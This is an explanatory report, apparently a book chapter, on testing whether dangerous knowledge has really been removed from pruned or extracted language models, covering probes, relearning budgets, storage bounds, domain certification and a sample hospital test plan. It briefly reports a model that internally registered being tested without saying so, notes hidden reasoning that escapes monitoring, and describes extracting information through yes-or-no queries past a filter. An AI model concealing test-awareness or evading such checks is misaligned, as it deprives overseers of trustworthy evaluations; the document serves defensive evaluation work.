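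Testers can stop trying to retrain a skill into a pruned model once the same training teaches it to a filtered model, one whose original training data left out the subject. After that point, further training no longer tests whether pruning removed anything. The useful measure is therefore how much data and computation the pruned model needs to regain the skill, compared with how much the filtered model needs to learn it.

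### Reading knowledge from internal states

A model may work out an answer internally and then fail to give it. Researchers can look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from the numbers inside the model. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) uses probes to check whether a restriction removes knowledge or hides it, and is probably the most careful attempt to do so yet.

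They built on the nested networks of Rauba's team, in which an operator can restrict what the model can compute by lowering the rank of a weight matrix, without permanently pruning the model. Qwen3-1.7B, the main model, had 84 adjustable matrices with ten settings each. They aimed to find profiles, or combinations of settings, that would deny one user biology, another chemistry and a third cybersecurity, while all three shared a single set of weights.

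For a subject D and a profile c, Vanagas and colleagues define two kinds of separation:

behavioural: accuracy of the model's answers on D ≤ chance + ε

representational: accuracy of the best probe on D ≤ chance + δ

Here ε and δ are small tolerances, and "best" means the best within a class of probes chosen in advance. The second condition is stricter as long as that class includes the model's own way of turning its final state into an answer. In that case, a model that passes the second condition must also pass the first with the same tolerance. But a model can pass the first and fail the second if its state still contains the answer and its output doesn't use it.

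The search for profiles did not reward scores below chance, since a model has to identify the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

The researchers also split every test in half before measuring anything. They used one half to search for profiles and looked at the other only once, at the end. The next table shows how many percentage points each chosen profile removed from the score on its own subject, along with the unrestricted model's lead over guessing, which is the most a profile could remove.

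| Subject | Fall on the search half | Fall on the held-out half | Lead over guessing, held-out half | Perplexity, relative to the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 40.1 | 1.09 |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 22.8 | 1.10 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 16.6 | 1.12 |

On new questions, the effect on biology halved, the effect on chemistry shrank by two thirds, and the cybersecurity score went up slightly. The search had tried many profiles and kept those that looked best, some of which only happened to suit the questions in the search half. The side effects also failed to carry over. All three profiles seemed to improve scores in neighbouring subjects, such as college biology, on the search half, but lowered them on the held-out half. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the chosen chemistry profile raised the chemistry score by four points on new questions.

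Cybersecurity had no acceptable profile, because even the mildest one the search selected raised perplexity on general text by more than the 10% limit the team had set beforehand. In a follow-up, the strongest single settings affected cybersecurity answers only about 36% as much as biology and chemistry answers, partly because the model knew less about cybersecurity to begin with. When the researchers compared only questions that the full model got right, cybersecurity answers were affected about as much as biology answers, and chemistry answers were unusually easy to disrupt.

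To test whether their method removed knowledge or only hid it, Vanagas and colleagues compared the fall in the model's answer accuracy with the fall in the probe's accuracy. For comparison, they also built a model that hid its knowledge without losing any, by shuffling the full model's four answer letters after it had finished computing. On the held-out half, the gap between answers and probe was 13% of the shuffled model's gap for biology, 7% for chemistry and −5% for cybersecurity. They conclude that at usable settings their method mostly removes knowledge instead of masking it.

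Yet probes at each layer showed that knowledge of the subjects was still readable at the final layer. The two results are consistent because the profiles removed so little. The biology score fell from about 65% to 61%, whereas behavioural separation would have required a score near 25%. The little knowledge that disappeared from the answers mostly disappeared from the internal states too, and the rest remained visible in both. This is decent evidence about how the method works, but no profile came close to removing a subject.

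A probe can miss knowledge that a model has. On the full model, the chemistry probe was right 34.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 47.8% of the time. A low probe score is therefore good evidence that knowledge is absent only if the same probe detects that knowledge well in the original model.

The team also tried to detect hiding without looking inside the model. They predicted that when they combined two profiles, real suppression would persist and suppression that only masked a capability would tend to disappear. On the search half, the correlation between a profile's masking gap and the accuracy that returned was 0.88. On the held-out half it was −0.39, which could easily be chance with only 13 profiles, and the researchers report the detector as a failure. The correlation was high on the search half because the search had inflated both numbers.

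Combining profiles usually made suppression slightly deeper, but it could also cause disproportionately large side effects. In SmolLM2, no single profile changed the score in distant subjects such as philosophy by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by about 17 points. A developer who combines several restrictions therefore has to test them together.

Extracted models should also be tested on fresh questions. A developer who tries 50 masks and keeps the one with the lowest virology score has selected partly for luck, and only new questions can show how much. Even then, the results describe average accuracy for people who can only send the model questions. Vanagas and colleagues say their restrictions don't withstand retraining.

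Newer tools try to translate a model's internal states into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description. Used before the release of one Anthropic model, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. Such a tool could detect virology content in the internal states of a subnetwork extracted for translation. Finding no such content would be weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction without explicitly rewarding faithful descriptions, and because knowledge that a prompt does not call on may never appear in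 the internal state.

### Counting the bits

A network can't contain more information than its weights can store, so its size sets a different kind of bound, one that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of questions.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this storage by training small GPT-style models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them, and the amount it has stored is the number of bits by which it shortens their encoding. As the researchers added sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

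This figure measures what training achieved, so the true capacity could be higher, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. They cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits from a different method, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in another set-up, also noting that its figures are not upper limits. The only strict limit is the file size, which is 16 bits per weight at the usual precision.

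To see what these numbers allow, suppose that good compression reduces a book to 100 kilobytes.

| Weights | Storage at 3.6 bits per weight | Books | File size at 16 bits per weight | Books, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.45 MB | 4 or 5 | 2 MB | 20 |
| 4.2 billion | 1.9 GB | 19,000 | 8.4 GB | 84,000 |
| 10 billion | 4.5 GB | 45,000 | 20 GB | 200,000 |

A model with a million weights that has to store a language and the knowledge for its job can't also contain a virology library. This guarantee holds against prompts, fine-tuning and attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, a few pages of instructions would still fit, so the guarantee rules out broad expertise but not one short recipe. It also doesn't stop an attacker from adding new knowledge.

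For a model with ten billion weights, the bound is useless because it leaves room for far more virology than anyone needs. The 4.2-billion-weight row describes the smallest translator that Martin's team extracted. That translator would have to be about a thousand times smaller for size alone to give a meaningful bound, and at that size it probably couldn't translate.

### A guarantee for every prompt

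A formal guarantee would cover all prompts, including those that no tester tried. Emde and colleagues proposed one in 2025 under the name domain certification. The operator runs the general model L together with a small guide model G, which has trained only on text from the wanted job. The system releases an answer y to a prompt x only if

L(y | x) ≤ c · G(y),

where c is a limit that grows with the length of the answer. The chance that a single attempt releases y is then at most c · G(y), and this holds for every prompt because G(y) does not depend on the prompt.

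Suppose the general model needs 1.5 bits per token for whatever it writes. The guide needs 4 bits per token for an ordinary patient leaflet and 10 for a laboratory protocol, and the operator allows a difference of up to 3. The leaflet passes with a difference of 2.5, and the protocol fails with a difference of 8.5. An attacker might try to get the protocol released by finding a prompt that makes the general model less certain. But the protocol would pass only if the general model needed at least 7 bits per token for it, and the model would then almost never write it. For a particular protocol of 200 tokens, the chance of release is at most 2⁻¹⁴⁰⁰ per attempt.

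That number is so small partly because it refers to one exact wording. The chance of releasing any harmful protocol depends on the total probability the guide gives to all such protocols, which is hard to calculate. Short answers are also a weakness, because "yes" and "no" are plausible text in a leaflet. The guide therefore gives them a fair probability, and someone could extract information through a long series of yes-or-no questions.

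Most importantly, the guarantee covers what the system releases, not what the general model can do. Anyone who copies the hospital's files can run the general model without the check. In the terms used for extracted models, the check provably suppresses the capability but does not remove it. It would still be a sensible addition to a translator that stays on the hospital's own servers.

No comparable proof exists for removing knowledge from a language model's weights. Vanagas and colleagues leave open how to turn average-case separation into a worst-case guarantee. Barez and colleagues make a related point about personal data, which is that the law treats deletion as either done or not done, while existing checks can give only probabilities.

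### Explaining the whole network

The strongest evidence that a capability is absent would be a complete explanation of the network. If researchers knew what every part computed and how the parts could combine, they could check whether any of it provided a capability in virology. The explanation would have to be complete in the sense used for circuits, with no backup copy left outside it, and would have to cover behaviour on untested inputs.

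Researchers disagree about how far away this is. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that modern networks are much easier to understand than most of the field believes. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

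Cammarata calls this an informal essay and a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If the percentages are right, finding the neurons for a subject should become much easier, but that would not prove a subject is absent. In a model of that size, a few per cent of the neurons is still tens of thousands, and a neuron with one clear job, such as recognising a list of steps, can take part in many skills.

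Some of the largest research teams no longer make fully explaining neural networks their main goal. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the networks' mechanisms, but now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which may make problems harder to catch by reading what they write. Another is that the company needs to find out why its models have sometimes misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had already announced a similar change at Google DeepMind.

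A full explanation may still be possible despite the shift, but a developer who wants to release an extracted model soon should not plan on having one. The leading companies currently rely on judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims only that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and lists as a limitation that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

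### A test plan for one extracted model

Suppose the hospital wants a model that rewrites patient leaflets in plain English and has no useful knowledge of dangerous biology. The hospital could start from the unfiltered 6.9-billion-weight model that O'Brien's team released, because a filtered version exists for comparison.

Pruning damages a network's general ability to learn, so an extracted model might relearn virology slowly for that reason alone. A fair comparison requires pruning the filtered model by the same method and amount, then giving it the same recovery training on leaflets. The two networks then differ mainly in whether the model each was pruned from had ever learned the dangerous material.

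1. Before extracting anything, write down the forbidden material, the largest attack the model must withstand and the result that would count as a pass. Lock away half of the test questions.
2. Extract both models and have clinicians check their leaflets against the original model's, especially doses and units. If the extracted model fails here, the rest is pointless.
3. Put 3,000 independent open-ended questions on the forbidden material to the extracted model, including disguised requests and requests in other languages. Allow several attempts at each, and use settings that discourage looping. Test questions that come with a helpful passage separately, because filtered models also do well on those.
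4. Train probes on every layer of the extracted model, the pruned filtered model and the original. Discard any probe that can't read the knowledge in the original.
5. Fine-tune both pruned models on 0.5, 5, 50 and 300 million tokens of relevant text, with several learning rates and random seeds. Where possible, test on facts that the text leaves out, as Deeb and Roger did. Record the best score at each budget, and the EDL.

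The results might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the test is one on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Tokens needed to reach 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52% | 0 |
| Extracted | 26% | 4 million |
| Filtered, then pruned | 25% | 60 million |

The extracted model would answer questions no better than the filtered one, but restoring its knowledge would take only about 7% as much text as teaching it afresh, so most of what the model needed must have survived. A model that passed the test would need roughly 60 million tokens, as the filtered model does. With 1,000 questions, a difference of less than about four points between two models could be chance, so the hospital should decide in advance how large a difference it can tolerate and use enough questions to detect it.

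Passing the test would justify the claim that stealing the extracted model is no more useful than stealing one that never learned the tested subject, for attacks up to the size tested. That claim would not cover subjects that nobody thought to test, although removing those is the main reason to use extraction.

Random sampling could help with skills unrelated to leaflets. The hospital could compile a long list of them, from chess to tax law, and pick 59 at random. If the model lacked all 59, the hospital could be 95% confident, by the same formula as before, that the model had kept less than about 5% of the list. Nobody is likely to train 59 filtered models for comparison, so testers would have to rely on prompts and a short relearning test for most of these skills. If even one skill came back almost at once, that would show that the model was not as narrow as it looked.
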